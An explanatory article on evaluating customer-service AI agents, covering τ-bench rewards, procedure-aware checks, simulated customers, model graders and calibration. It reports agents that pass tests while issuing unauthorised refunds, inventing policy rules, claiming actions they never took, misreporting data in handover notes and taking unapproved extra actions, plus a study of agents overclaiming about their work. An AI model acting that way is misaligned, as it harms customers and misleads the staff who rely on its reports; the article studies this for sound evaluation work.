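The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the one in the answer key, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's replies contain every required fact, and 0 otherwise. The score is their product, so both must be 1 for the agent to score 1. For example, an agent that makes the right refund but omits a required fact gets 0.

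Comparing the whole database also catches changes the agent shouldn't have made. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on business tasks, lists several that can accompany a retail return, including a duplicate support ticket and a refund for an ineligible item. The check on the replies is much cruder because it only looks for specific strings. If the shop required the string "2 April", a draft with "April 2nd" would fail, and one that said "you can't return the headphones by 2 April" would pass.

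This design works only if each task has one correct end state. Yao and colleagues checked for ambiguous instructions by running every retail task more than 40 times with a language model and inspecting the tasks it rarely or never passed. Many answer keys were still wrong, as Princeton University's list of errors in the airline part shows.

They also ran the test without giving the agent the policy. The score of GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024 when they ran it, dropped only from 61.2% to 56.8% on retail tasks, but from 33.2% to 10.8% on airline tasks. Most of the retail rules were close enough to common sense for the model to do without them. The shop's assistant might likewise get the 30-day rule right because many shops have the same rule. To find out, the shop could change the period to 23 days in a copy of the policy and see whether the drafts change too.

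Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of 1 "might be a necessary but not sufficient condition" for success. Their example is an agent that issues a return without asking the customer to confirm it. The policy requires confirmation, but the database ends up the same either way. The reward is an even weaker check when the right outcome is a refusal, because the database should then stay unchanged. An agent that changes nothing passes the database half of the test, even if it has quoted false rules to the customer.

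*Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 τ²-bench conversations in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had earned a perfect reward and found at least one broken procedure in 48 of them (83%). Some of the violations were trivial, so a figure like 83% is hard to interpret without knowing which rules the agent broke. In 11 instances, the agent did a sum itself instead of using the calculator the policy required, and one of the sums the paper quotes, $248 + $259 = $507, is correct.

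### Procedure-Aware Evaluation

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), who work for the travel technology company Amadeus, describe a method called Procedure-Aware Evaluation. It makes four comparisons in each conversation. The examples below all come from τ-bench airline conversations that earned full reward.

| Comparison | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| The agent's actions against the policy | The customer chose a travel certificate for a refund. When the system rejected it, the agent used a gift card without asking. |
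| Its statements about the policy against the policy | The agent described a 48-hour free cancellation period that did not exist. |
| The actions it claimed or agreed to take against those it took | The customer confirmed a cancellation or a transfer to staff, and the agent never made the tool call. |
| The data it reported against the data it retrieved | The agent gave a flight's departure time as 5 pm. The system had returned 11 pm. |

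The unauthorised gift card is similar to a refund to the wrong card at the shop. τ-bench passed it because the same gift card happened to be in the answer key. In another case, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up the account, which showed regular membership, but described the customer as a Gold member in its handover note to staff. The agent passed because the database hadn't changed, though a member of staff who trusted the note might have paid compensation that the customer wasn't entitled to.

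Cao and colleagues tested three models on the retail and airline tasks, with four attempts at each task. GPT-4.1 played the customer, and GPT-5 judged the conversations with access to the policy, the answer key and the full transcript. Under the stricter standard, a success counted only if it passed all four comparisons and two further checks: whether the agent had respected the customer's stated wishes, and whether it had answered their direct questions.

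| Model and domain | Success by τ-bench's reward | Success with no violation | Share of successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Between 27% and 78% of the counted successes therefore contained at least one violation. On retail tasks, Mistral beat Kimi by the original reward but lost to it under the stricter standard, which counts violations. No model got through all four attempts without a violation on more than 24% of tasks.

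The models broke the rules in different ways. In the airline conversations counted as successes, GPT-5's most common fault was an action that the policy forbade, Kimi's was a false statement about the policy, and Mistral's was false data. One Mistral conversation combined false data with a forbidden action. The agent quoted $69 for an upgrade, the customer agreed, and the agent charged $209. These differences matter to a developer because code that blocks forbidden refunds would do little to stop an assistant from inventing rules.

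These figures depend on the judge's accuracy, which Cao and colleagues checked in three ways. For 238 reports of harmful or unnecessary actions, they had software look for actions missing from the answer key, which confirmed 215 (90%). They read a random sample of 150 reports of other errors and agreed with 134 (89%). They also read all 131 airline successes in which the judge had found a violation, and confirmed 124. Removing the seven false alarms lowers the airline shares to about 25% for GPT-5, 35% for Kimi and 75% for Mistral, so they can't account for much of the result.

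All three checks started from errors the judge had reported, so none measured how many violations it had missed, and the true shares could be higher. This matters most for GPT-5, which was both the judge and one of the models tested. Model graders can favour their own output, and if GPT-5 judged its own mistakes more leniently, its 27% is too low and its lead over the others too large. The researchers could have tested this by reading a sample of the conversations the judge had passed, or by using a second judge from another developer. The evidence that many conversations counted as successes contained violations is strong, but the evidence that GPT-5 had the smallest share is weaker.

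*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) supports the general finding with other models. It used τ³-bench, a later version of the test, and labelled at least one policy violation in 123 of 164 conversations by GLM-4.7-Flash and 151 of 163 by Qwen3-30B-A3B. Its labels matched people's labels on 27 of the 30 conversations that had both. These are small models, though, and the counts include conversations in which the model failed the task anyway.

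Procedure-Aware Evaluation also treats every violation as equally serious, a limit that Cao and colleagues acknowledge. An unanswered question counts as much as a $140 overcharge. A company should count violations separately for each rule and record their severity.

### Simulated customers

A test case with only one message can't show how an assistant handles a customer who leaves out the order number, changes their mind or argues. Testing this with people means hiring someone to play the customer in every conversation, and again after each change to the prompt. A language model can play the customer much more cheaply, repeat the same scenario many times, vary the customer's temper and hold back information. In *PersonaChatBench*, the customer's opening message gives a goal and an identity but leaves out the facts that decide the case, so the agent has to ask for them or look them up.

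Simulated customers sometimes depart from their instructions. Yao and colleagues read 50 failed airline conversations for each of four ways of running the simulator, and blamed the simulated customer for 2% to 4% of the failures. Reading only failures couldn't reveal errors that helped an agent pass. Cao and colleagues describe such an error. An agent had correctly refused to cancel or change a ticket and offered to book a new one. The simulated customer accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to make the booking. The agent passed because the answer key expected no changes, but it would have failed if it had made the booking, which the policy allowed and the customer wanted.

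A simulated customer can also follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike a real one. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2 throughout, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It scored higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

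| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers all at once, whereas a person might write only that they need help with a return. When something went wrong, the simulators were more likely to suggest an alternative than to complain. Tests that use them therefore provide little evidence of how an assistant handles vague or angry customers.

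Telling the simulator to behave more like a person can make it less like one overall. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some of its habits moved closer to people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and the agent's success rates with the simulator matched its success rates with people less closely.

The human participants in the same study rated whether the agent had done what they wanted. They judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this disagreement. But customers will often be pleased with a refund that the policy forbids, so their ratings can't replace policy checks.

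The choice of simulator also affects the score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A company that switches simulators between two versions of its assistant could easily mistake such a difference for an improvement in the assistant.

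Seshadri and colleagues then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks. The agent succeeded with only 39.0% of the American participants on tasks it had passed in 60% of simulated runs, and with 30.8% on tasks it had never passed in simulation. Chance may explain some of the second gap, because the researchers chose tasks that the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, and it might have passed a sixth. Chance explains the first gap less readily.

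The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4% of conversations) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). The gap was wider among people aged 55 and over, at 33.4% and 52.1%, though the 33.4% comes from only 22 participants. A simulator that always writes in the same style would not have revealed this gap, so a company should test with people who write the way its customers do.

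A company with many past conversations could train its own simulator. Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, did this at the telecoms company Orange by fine-tuning small models (training existing models further) on 87,677 technical support chats between customers and staff. Sixteen volunteers then compared pairs of conversations without knowing which were real. They rated conversations from the best small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, almost as realistic as the real ones. Conversations from GPT-4o-mini, a larger model working from a prompt alone, were rated the least realistic.

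A program trained to tell real conversations from generated ones was much more accurate. It was right 97.7% of the time on conversations from the best small model and 100% of the time on those from GPT-4o-mini, where guessing would give 50%. Generated conversations can therefore look right individually but still differ from real ones as a group. The small models played both the customer and the support agent, so some of the clues may have come from the agent's messages. The researchers also didn't test whether an assistant would get the same score with their simulated customers as with real ones, which is what a company most needs to know.

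Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard. Suppose the shop runs 60 cases each way. The assistant passes eight cases only with the simulated customer and two only with a person, and gets the same result both ways on the other 50. If *b* and *c* are the two unequal counts and *n* is the number of cases, the simulator raises the success rate by

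(*b* − *c*) / *n* = (8 − 2) / 60 = 10 percentage points,

with a standard error of

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n* = 5.1 points.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 20 points. Sixty cases are enough to suggest that the simulator is too easy, but too few to estimate by how much. The people should be from outside the development team, since developers know what the assistant handles well and may unintentionally avoid the rest.

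### Scores in 2026

In the first scores that Yao and colleagues published, GPT-4o led with 61.2% on retail tasks and 35.2% on airline tasks. Leading models now routinely exceed 80% on these and on the later telecoms tasks, according to *τ-knowledge*, an undated 2026 update from Sierra, the company that developed τ-bench. A harder test from Sierra gives a better idea of what agents still get wrong.

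*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) replaced the single policy document with 698 documents about an invented bank's products and procedures. The agent has to search these documents during the conversation, and it can't use some of its tools until it finds the documents that mention them. The 97 tasks require an average of 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects requests for a higher limit while a dispute is open, so the agent has to resolve the dispute first. Many agents simply took the requests in the order the customer made them.

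| Date | Best score on the banking tasks | Model |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 25.5% | GPT-5.2 |
| Later in 2026 (Sierra's update) | 37.4% | GPT-5.5 |
| Start of December 2026 | 51.3% | Qwen3.8 Max |

The December figure comes from the *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, keeps up to date. Grok 4.6 followed with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. With 97 tasks, one task is worth about one percentage point, so the three models are roughly level. The rise since March is far too large to be chance, but the testing conditions also changed. Sierra's update let each model combine three search methods, while the March tests allowed only one at a time.

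Even when Shi and colleagues gave each agent exactly the documents it needed, the best score in March was only 39.7%, so better search alone would not have solved the tasks. With all 698 documents in the prompt, the best score was about 12%. When they analyzed the failures, they found that agents often guessed what a vague request meant instead of asking, and that others believed the customer too readily. In one task, the system showed that a dispute was still under review, the customer claimed that the bank had approved it, and many agents paid out the credit without checking.

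The shop's returns policy fits in three sentences, and few of its customers will need information from 18 documents, so these scores don't mean that half of its drafts would be wrong. The scores are a more serious warning for a bank or an insurer, and may still be too favourable, because the test scores the final database and can miss a rule the assistant broke earlier.

Sierra also reports that many models did everything the task required but also did something the customer hadn't approved, such as filing a fraud dispute alongside a card replacement. If the shop checked only for the right refund, it would miss an extra action like this. After each test conversation, the shop should compare the customer's whole record with the expected one.

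## Choosing a grader, and the errors each kind makes

Code can compare a customer's record with the expected one, but most of the promises in a draft are in its wording, which a grader has to read. Graders range from a text search that costs almost nothing to a member of staff who spends minutes on each draft.

### Code, word overlap and embeddings

A customer asks the invented shop about returning headphones. The reference reply is "You can return the headphones within 30 days of delivery, and we will refund the card that you paid with." One draft matches it word for word. Another differs only in saying "60 days". A third is correct but worded differently: "Sure, just post them back up to 30 days after they arrive and the money goes to your original card."

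| Draft | Contains "30 days" | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "30 days" | Yes | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| "60 days" | No | 95% | 89% | 0.96 |
| Correct, in other words | Yes | 25% | 5% | 0.26 |

The cheapest grader is a line of code that searches the draft for "30 days". It grades all three drafts correctly but, like the string checks in τ-bench, would fail a correct draft that used "thirty days" instead. Code works best on values that it can first convert to a standard form. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources*, put 1,680 questions about a simulated retailer's records to ten language models. On the 10,890 answers that were numbers, dates, names or lists, code that standardised the format marked 46.8% correct and a model grader marked 47.3%. A plain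 text search did much worse once the answers included free text, marking 34.5% of GPT-5.4's answers correct, compared with the model grader's 50.8%.

ROUGE is a family of scores that measure how many words a text shares with a reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. The "60 days" draft shares 19 of the reference's 20 words and 17 of its 19 pairs, while the correct paraphrase shares only five words and one pair, so any pass mark low enough to accept the paraphrase would also accept the draft with the wrong deadline.

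Embeddings are the lists of numbers that the assistant's document search uses to represent texts. The grader compares two of them, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity,

*a* · *b* / (|*a*| |*b*|),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. The table uses a very crude embedding, a count of each word, and gives the wrong draft 23/24, or 0.96. A proper embedding model would score the paraphrase much higher, because "post back" and "return" mean nearly the same. But it would probably also put "60 days" very close to "30 days", since the two phrases turn up in similar sentences.

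The software company Dropbox had this trouble with its search assistant, Dash. In *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale*, Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia (2025) report that answers citing no source received high ROUGE scores, and answers with invented file names scored high on BERTScore, an embedding measure. The scores helped them catch answers that were very far off, but little else.

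### Model graders and people

A model grader with a reference answer reads the customer's message and decides whether the draft means the same as the reference. It should pass the paraphrase and fail "60 days". In the retail study, three people marked 2,500 of the answers, and the model grader agreed with them almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.96 (1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance would give). Choi and colleagues attribute this to well-defined reference answers. Replies to customers are often less clear-cut, and this kind of grader can still miss an invented restocking fee.

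A grader that also has the source documents is more likely to catch such a claim, as Verint's comparison suggested. But it still gives one verdict on the whole reply, so a reply with four true statements and one false one can pass.

Claim-by-claim checking splits the draft into single statements and checks each against the sources. The shop's harmful draft makes four statements: the customer can return the headphones by 2 April, can return the opened program, will get €140, and will get it on a sister's card. Only the first is true, and the grader's output shows where the other three went wrong. In *AuthTrace* (2026), a person who reviewed two sets of 1,000 verdicts on single pieces of evidence agreed with 91.2% of one set and 88.4% of the other.

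The method can't find omissions, because a draft that leaves out the warning about the seal makes no false claim. Errors on single claims also accumulate across a draft. If the grader wrongly rejects 3% of true claims, independently, it will fail about 14% (1 − 0.97⁵) of drafts whose five claims are all true.

Model graders are now cheap enough that price is seldom a reason to avoid them. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) obtained 5,003 verdicts, each on a single criterion, for $1.84 from GPT-5.6 Luna and $20.59 from Gemini 3.8 Flash. A person spending two minutes on each verdict would need about 167 hours. The same job cost six cents with Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. In 27 comparisons with model graders, Jev was significantly more accurate in four and significantly less accurate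 in four.

Human graders can notice faults that nobody thought to put in the instructions, such as a cheerful "No problem!" to a customer whose parcel contained broken glass. But they get tired and disagree with each other. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), two reviewers marked 852 yes/no criteria on critiques of software designs and agreed on 89.6% of them. A single model verdict agreed with a reviewer 89.9% of the time. At Dropbox, model graders did most of the marking, and engineers reviewed 5% to 10% of the test answers by hand for each release. The shop could divide the work the same way and have people read every draft the model grader flags as possibly harmful.

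### Faithful drafts and correct drafts

A draft is faithful if its sources support every claim in it, and correct if it gives the customer the right answer under the current rules. A draft can be faithful but incorrect. For example, it might accurately quote last year's returns page when the rules have since changed, or correctly explain the 30-day rule to a customer who asked whether the refund could go to another card.

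Choi and colleagues measured the two separately. One model grader compared all 16,800 answers with the reference answers. A second grader, which wasn't given the reference answers, checked whether the evidence the system had retrieved supported every claim in each answer.

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence supports every claim | 42.0% | 24.7% |
| Evidence does not support every claim | 0.9% | 32.4% |

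Thirty-seven percent of the fully supported answers were wrong. A company that measured only faithfulness would have reported a score of 66.7%, but only 42.9% of the answers were correct. Many of these questions required several linked lookups, and a system can look up the wrong product and then report that product's figures accurately. The gap should be smaller for the shop, because its questions are simpler.

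The shop should therefore check each draft against both the passages the assistant retrieved and the current rules attached to the test case. If a draft is faithful to the passages but wrong, the fault is probably in the document search or in an old help page. If it is unfaithful, the model or its prompt is the likelier cause. A draft that is correct but unfaithful may be a lucky guess, and could become wrong when the shop changes its policy.

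### Designing the grading instruction

Pass or fail suits a policy rule better than a five-point scale, because the shop either owes the refund or doesn't. Model graders also seem to be less accurate with scales. In one test in *Autorubric* (2026), the grader gave exactly the right mark 87% of the time on factual accuracy, which was pass or fail, and 38% to 58% of the time on criteria with several levels, where it was usually within one level. But factual accuracy was the only pass/fail criterion, and it may have been easier to judge. The graders in *AuthTrace* used a scale from 0 to 3 and disagreed with people mostly over whether an answer deserved a 1 or a 2.

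A scale is still useful for qualities such as tone. Of the numeric scales compared in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), 0 to 5 gave the best agreement with people and 0 to 10 the worst. At Dropbox, a missing citation blocked a change to the assistant, while scores for tone only went onto a dashboard.

A single overall mark doesn't show which rule the draft broke. It is also prone to the halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the marks for others. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 2,377 school essays and found that asking about each criterion in a separate request halved the effect. The gain in accuracy may be small, since Rao and Callison-Burch reached the same main conclusions whether the grader saw one criterion or the whole list. But separate verdicts let code fail any draft that breaks even one rule.

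A grader can compare two drafts and choose the better one instead of marking each separately. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that comparisons agree better with people's judgments but are more easily swayed by length and tone. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) added irrelevant features, such as a more assertive tone, to the worse answer. This often flipped the grader's preference but hardly changed its marks for single answers. However, *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found that GPT-5 gave two answers the same score in 67% of pairs, and that direct comparison recovered differences the ties had hidden. Comparison could help the shop choose between two versions of its assistant, but for a release decision the shop needs to know the share of drafts that are right, which comparison doesn't measure because the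 better of two drafts can still be wrong.

Asking for reasons before the verdict helps small models most. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), it raised the accuracy of small graders by 10.5 points. Seven worked examples in the prompt added only 4.5 points and cost 4.5 times as much to run. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), removing the reasons made weaker models much less consistent on hard cases, while a few of the strongest held steady or improved slightly. Reasoning beyond a model's default level seems to help little. The graders that Rao and Callison-Burch tested cost 25% to 108% more at high effort than at medium effort, and their overall accuracy at high effort differed from the default by at most half a point.

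For the customer who received the headphones on 3 March, one of the shop's grading instructions could read:

> You are checking one point in a shop's reply to a customer. Below are the customer's message, the order data, the shop's rules on that date, and the reply.
>
> Check whether the reply gives 2 April as the last day for returning the headphones.
>
> Answer PASS if a customer would understand this from the reply, whatever words it uses. Answer FAIL if the reply gives no date, gives another date, or contradicts itself. Answer CANNOT TELL if the material below does not settle this.
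>
> Ignore length, formatting and tone. Do not rely on what other shops do. Copy out the sentence that decides your verdict, explain the verdict in one or two sentences, and write PASS, FAIL or CANNOT TELL alone on the last line.

The copied sentence lets a person check the verdict in seconds, which matters because model graders can invent faults or misdescribe the answer, as *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports. A draft marked CANNOT TELL goes to a person. Code should reject any last line that isn't a permitted mark, since graders don't always keep to them. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) tried five graders on a coaching assistant for dental hygiene students, and one gave 8% of its scores between the permitted levels.

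Much longer instructions may not be worth writing. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that more detailed criteria made a grader less sensitive to the wording of its prompt but hardly better at telling good answers from bad. Small changes in wording can make a grader stricter or more lenient, so the shop should record which version of the instructions was used for each mark.

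### Patterned errors and their remedies

A grader's random mistakes partly cancel out over hundreds of drafts, but errors in the same direction don't. The best known of these is a preference for long answers. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested graders in several languages. When people called two answers equally good but the grader chose one, it chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish.

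The size and direction of the length preference depend on the model. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models from 2024 and 2025 pairs of answers in which one was longer but no better. The share of choices for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter was +0.44 for Llama 3.3, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Formatting had a larger effect. Four of the five models strongly preferred answers with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose. The shop can prevent this by stripping the formatting before grading.

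Length bias is harder to remove. Asking the grader for reasons helps somewhat. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, this raised a small grader's consistency on padded answers from 73.9% to 83.5%. Soumik combined reasons, explicit criteria and a second comparison in the opposite order. Agreement with people rose by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but did not rise significantly for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The shop can test its own grader by adding two harmless sentences to fifty drafts and counting how many verdicts change.

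When a grader compares two answers, their order can decide the result. In *PRIMEAPE*'s English comparisons, where each pair was shown in both orders, graders chose whichever answer came first both times in 18.9% of cases, and whichever came second both times in 2.2%. Soumik found almost no order effect, but measured it with pairs of identical answers, where a grader can easily call a tie. The way software reads the verdict also matters. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) examined 924 pairs on which the grader did not begin its reply with a verdict. The same position won in both orders on 89.7% of these pairs when software forced an immediate choice, compared with 47.5% when the grader could write first.

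The usual remedy for order bias is to run each comparison in both orders and count it as a tie if the two verdicts differ. This doubles the cost, but it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people by 4.7 points. Marking drafts one at a time avoids order bias altogether.

A grader may also score text from its own model family too highly. Choi and colleagues detected no such favouritism in the retail study. Their grader, Qwen3.6-Plus, was also one of the ten models under test, so they had two models from other developers, Muse-Spark-1.3 and MiMo-V2.6-Flash, re-mark all 16,800 answers. The Qwen grader scored the Qwen family 0.1 points lower than one of these models did and 0.8 points lower than the other. It scored its own answers 0.7 points higher than one did and 1.2 points lower than the other. DeShong and colleagues tested five graders and, by their criterion, found no favouritism either.

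*MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that graders tended to favour their own answers about images even when definite reference answers left little room for taste. Such results are hard to interpret because a model's own text may be better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. Using a grader from a different developer than the assistant's is a simple precaution. The shop should also hide who wrote each draft, since authorship labels can bias a grader in either direction, according to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026).

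Differences in leniency between graders can be much larger than differences between the assistants under test. The five graders that DeShong and colleagues used gave one assistant's answers average correctness scores from 0.73 to 0.95, but none scored the two assistants more than 0.036 apart. On essays from a Brazilian exam scored from 0 to 1,000, Sunkavalli's strictest and most lenient graders differed by 219 points on average, although all the graders ranked the essays about equally well. An assistant's score therefore means little unless the grader is named, and the company should never compare scores from different graders.

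Marking 30 to 100 essays by hand, then adjusting the grader to match those marks, removed most of the correctable error. In the worst case, the share of essays that the grader wrongly failed dropped from 56% to 10%. The adjustment doesn't identify which essays the grader misjudged, so it can correct the average but not individual marks. It also goes out of date when the model changes. All five model changes that Sunkavalli studied shifted the marks, by up to 133 points. Re-marking the same 20 essays after each change detected four of the five shifts.

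Finally, a grader may give a different verdict when it grades the same draft again. *Rating Roulette* (2025) measured this on open-ended chat answers, and *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) measured it on 774 reports by AI agents about their own work.

| Source | Grader | Repetition | Same verdict every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rating Roulette* | Qwen 3 | Three runs | 61.3% |
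| Rao and Callison-Burch | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Second run eight days later | 80.4% |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | GPT-5.6 Luna | Second run eight days later | 83.6% |
| *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity* | Claude Opus 4.8 | Eight runs | 91.1% |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Second run eight days later | 97.0% |
| Choi and colleagues | Qwen3.6-Plus | Three runs | 98.4% |

The tasks differ too much for these figures to rank the models, and changes on the provider's side may explain part of DeepSeek's figure. Averages can also hide a few very unstable cases. The two small graders in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) changed their verdict about 14% of the time overall, but one of them did so 56% of the time on a single question.

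Taking the majority of several runs makes the verdicts steadier, but not more accurate if the grader keeps making the same mistake. Sunkavalli found that averaged marks still fell short of a second trained person's on most of the essay sets. The shop would learn more by spending the money on human marks if its grader is already steady, though three runs of an unsteady grader can at least show which drafts a person should read.

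### Panels of graders

If each of several graders were right more often than not and they erred independently, a majority vote would be more accurate than any similar grader alone. In practice, language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, which is close to checking a draft against a policy. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If *k* is the number of graders and *φ* the average correlation between their errors, the panel is worth about

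*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent votes. With *k* = 9 and *φ* = 0.391, that is 2.18. Five graders would already give 1.96, and no number of similar ones could exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member alone was right on 71.8%. On two related tests, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Rao and Callison-Burch likewise found no test on which the middle verdict of three graders was significantly more accurate than the best single grader. In *SLR-Eval*, the majority of nine verdicts from three models agreed with the two human reviewers about one point more often than a single verdict did.

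A company usually doesn't know which grader is best until it has human marks to compare them with, so a panel of graders offers some protection against choosing a poor one. Two graders from different developers probably give most of that protection. The company can send the drafts they disagree on to a person, but someone should also read a sample of the drafts they agree on. In Kohli's main test, all nine models gave the same verdict on 319 items, and 9% of those verdicts were wrong.

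## Testing the grader against people

When all nine models in Kohli's test agreed on a wrong verdict, only the human marks revealed the mistake. A company also needs people to mark some of the drafts that its own grader marks. These drafts form a calibration set, which shows how often the grader is wrong and in which direction.

### Building a calibration set

The invented shop could build one like this:

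1. Finish the grader's instructions first, using other drafts. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends completely separate data for this step. Instructions that someone has adjusted to fit a set of marks will look more accurate on that set than on new drafts.
2. Draw drafts at random from those written by the assistant under test. If the shop draws some kinds of draft more heavily than others, it has to record by how much.
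3. Have at least two people who know the policy mark every draft separately. They need the rules and the account data, but they must not see the grader's verdict. Someone who has just read "FAIL, wrong date" will go looking for a wrong date.
4. Let the markers discuss the drafts they disagree on and settle a final mark for each. Keep the original marks too, because they show how often people disagree.
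5. Run the grader on the same drafts, with the model and settings it will use in the real test, and count how often its verdicts match the final marks.

If the grader can return CANNOT TELL, the shop should count those verdicts separately. Otherwise a grader that decides only the easy drafts could look accurate.

One example comes from Verint's question-answering service, which handles an average of 5.3 million chats a month. Casey and colleagues drew 55 answers at random from the internal customer-service set and 66 from HotpotQA. Three people agreed on a mark for each answer without seeing any grader's verdict. The researchers could then test five graders against the same human marks.

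### Sensitivity, specificity, J and kappa

The most accurate of the five graders was the one that read the source text. These are its results on the internal set.

| | Grader passed | Grader failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People marked right | 37 | 3 | 40 |
| People marked wrong | 5 | 9 | 14 |

Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the grader passes, here 37/40 = 92.5%. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails, here 9/14 = 64.3%. Youden's J combines the two:

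J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 0.925 + 0.643 − 1 = 0.57.

A perfect grader has a J of 1, and one that decides by coin toss has a J of 0. A grader that passes everything also has a J of 0, since its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is 0%.

The grader and the people agreed on 37 + 9 = 46 of the 54 answers, or 85%. That sounds good until one notices that a grader that passed everything would have agreed with them on 40 of the 54, or 74%. Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce. People marked 40 answers right and the grader passed 42. If the two sets of marks were unrelated, the expected agreement would be

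(40/54 × 42/54) + (14/54 × 12/54) = 63.4%,

and kappa is therefore

(0.852 − 0.634) / (1 − 0.634) = 0.60.

The grader's main weakness is that it passed 5 of the 14 wrong answers, which can't be seen from the 85%, the 0.60 or the overall pass rate. The grader passed 78% of the answers and people passed 74%. These rates are close because the grader's two kinds of error partly cancelled out. A company that fears wrong replies should look at specificity first.

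Agreement and kappa also depend on the share of wrong answers in the set. If this grader kept its sensitivity and specificity, it would agree with people on 78% of answers in a set where half were wrong, with a kappa of 0.57. With only 5% wrong, agreement would rise to 91% and kappa would fall to 0.38. Kappas from sets with different shares of wrong answers are therefore hard to compare.

Here are all five graders, with figures calculated from the counts Casey and colleagues published. Three come from the RAGAS toolkit. "Correctness" compares the answer with the reference answer, "faithfulness" checks that the source text supports the answer, and "relevance" checks that the answer addresses the question.

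| Test set | Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Verint, with source text | 92.5% | 64.3% | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Internal | Verint, reference answer only | 87.5% | 50.0% | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Internal | RAGAS correctness | 77.5% | 28.6% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Internal | RAGAS faithfulness | 90.0% | 21.4% | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Internal | RAGAS relevance | 82.5% | 14.3% | −0.03 | −0.04 |
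| HotpotQA | Verint, with source text | 89.7% | 100% | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| HotpotQA | Verint, reference answer only | 86.2% | 75.0% | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RAGAS correctness | 75.9% | 87.5% | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | RAGAS faithfulness | 81.0% | 0% | −0.19 | −0.16 |
| HotpotQA | RAGAS relevance | 67.2% | 62.5% | 0.30 | 0.16 |

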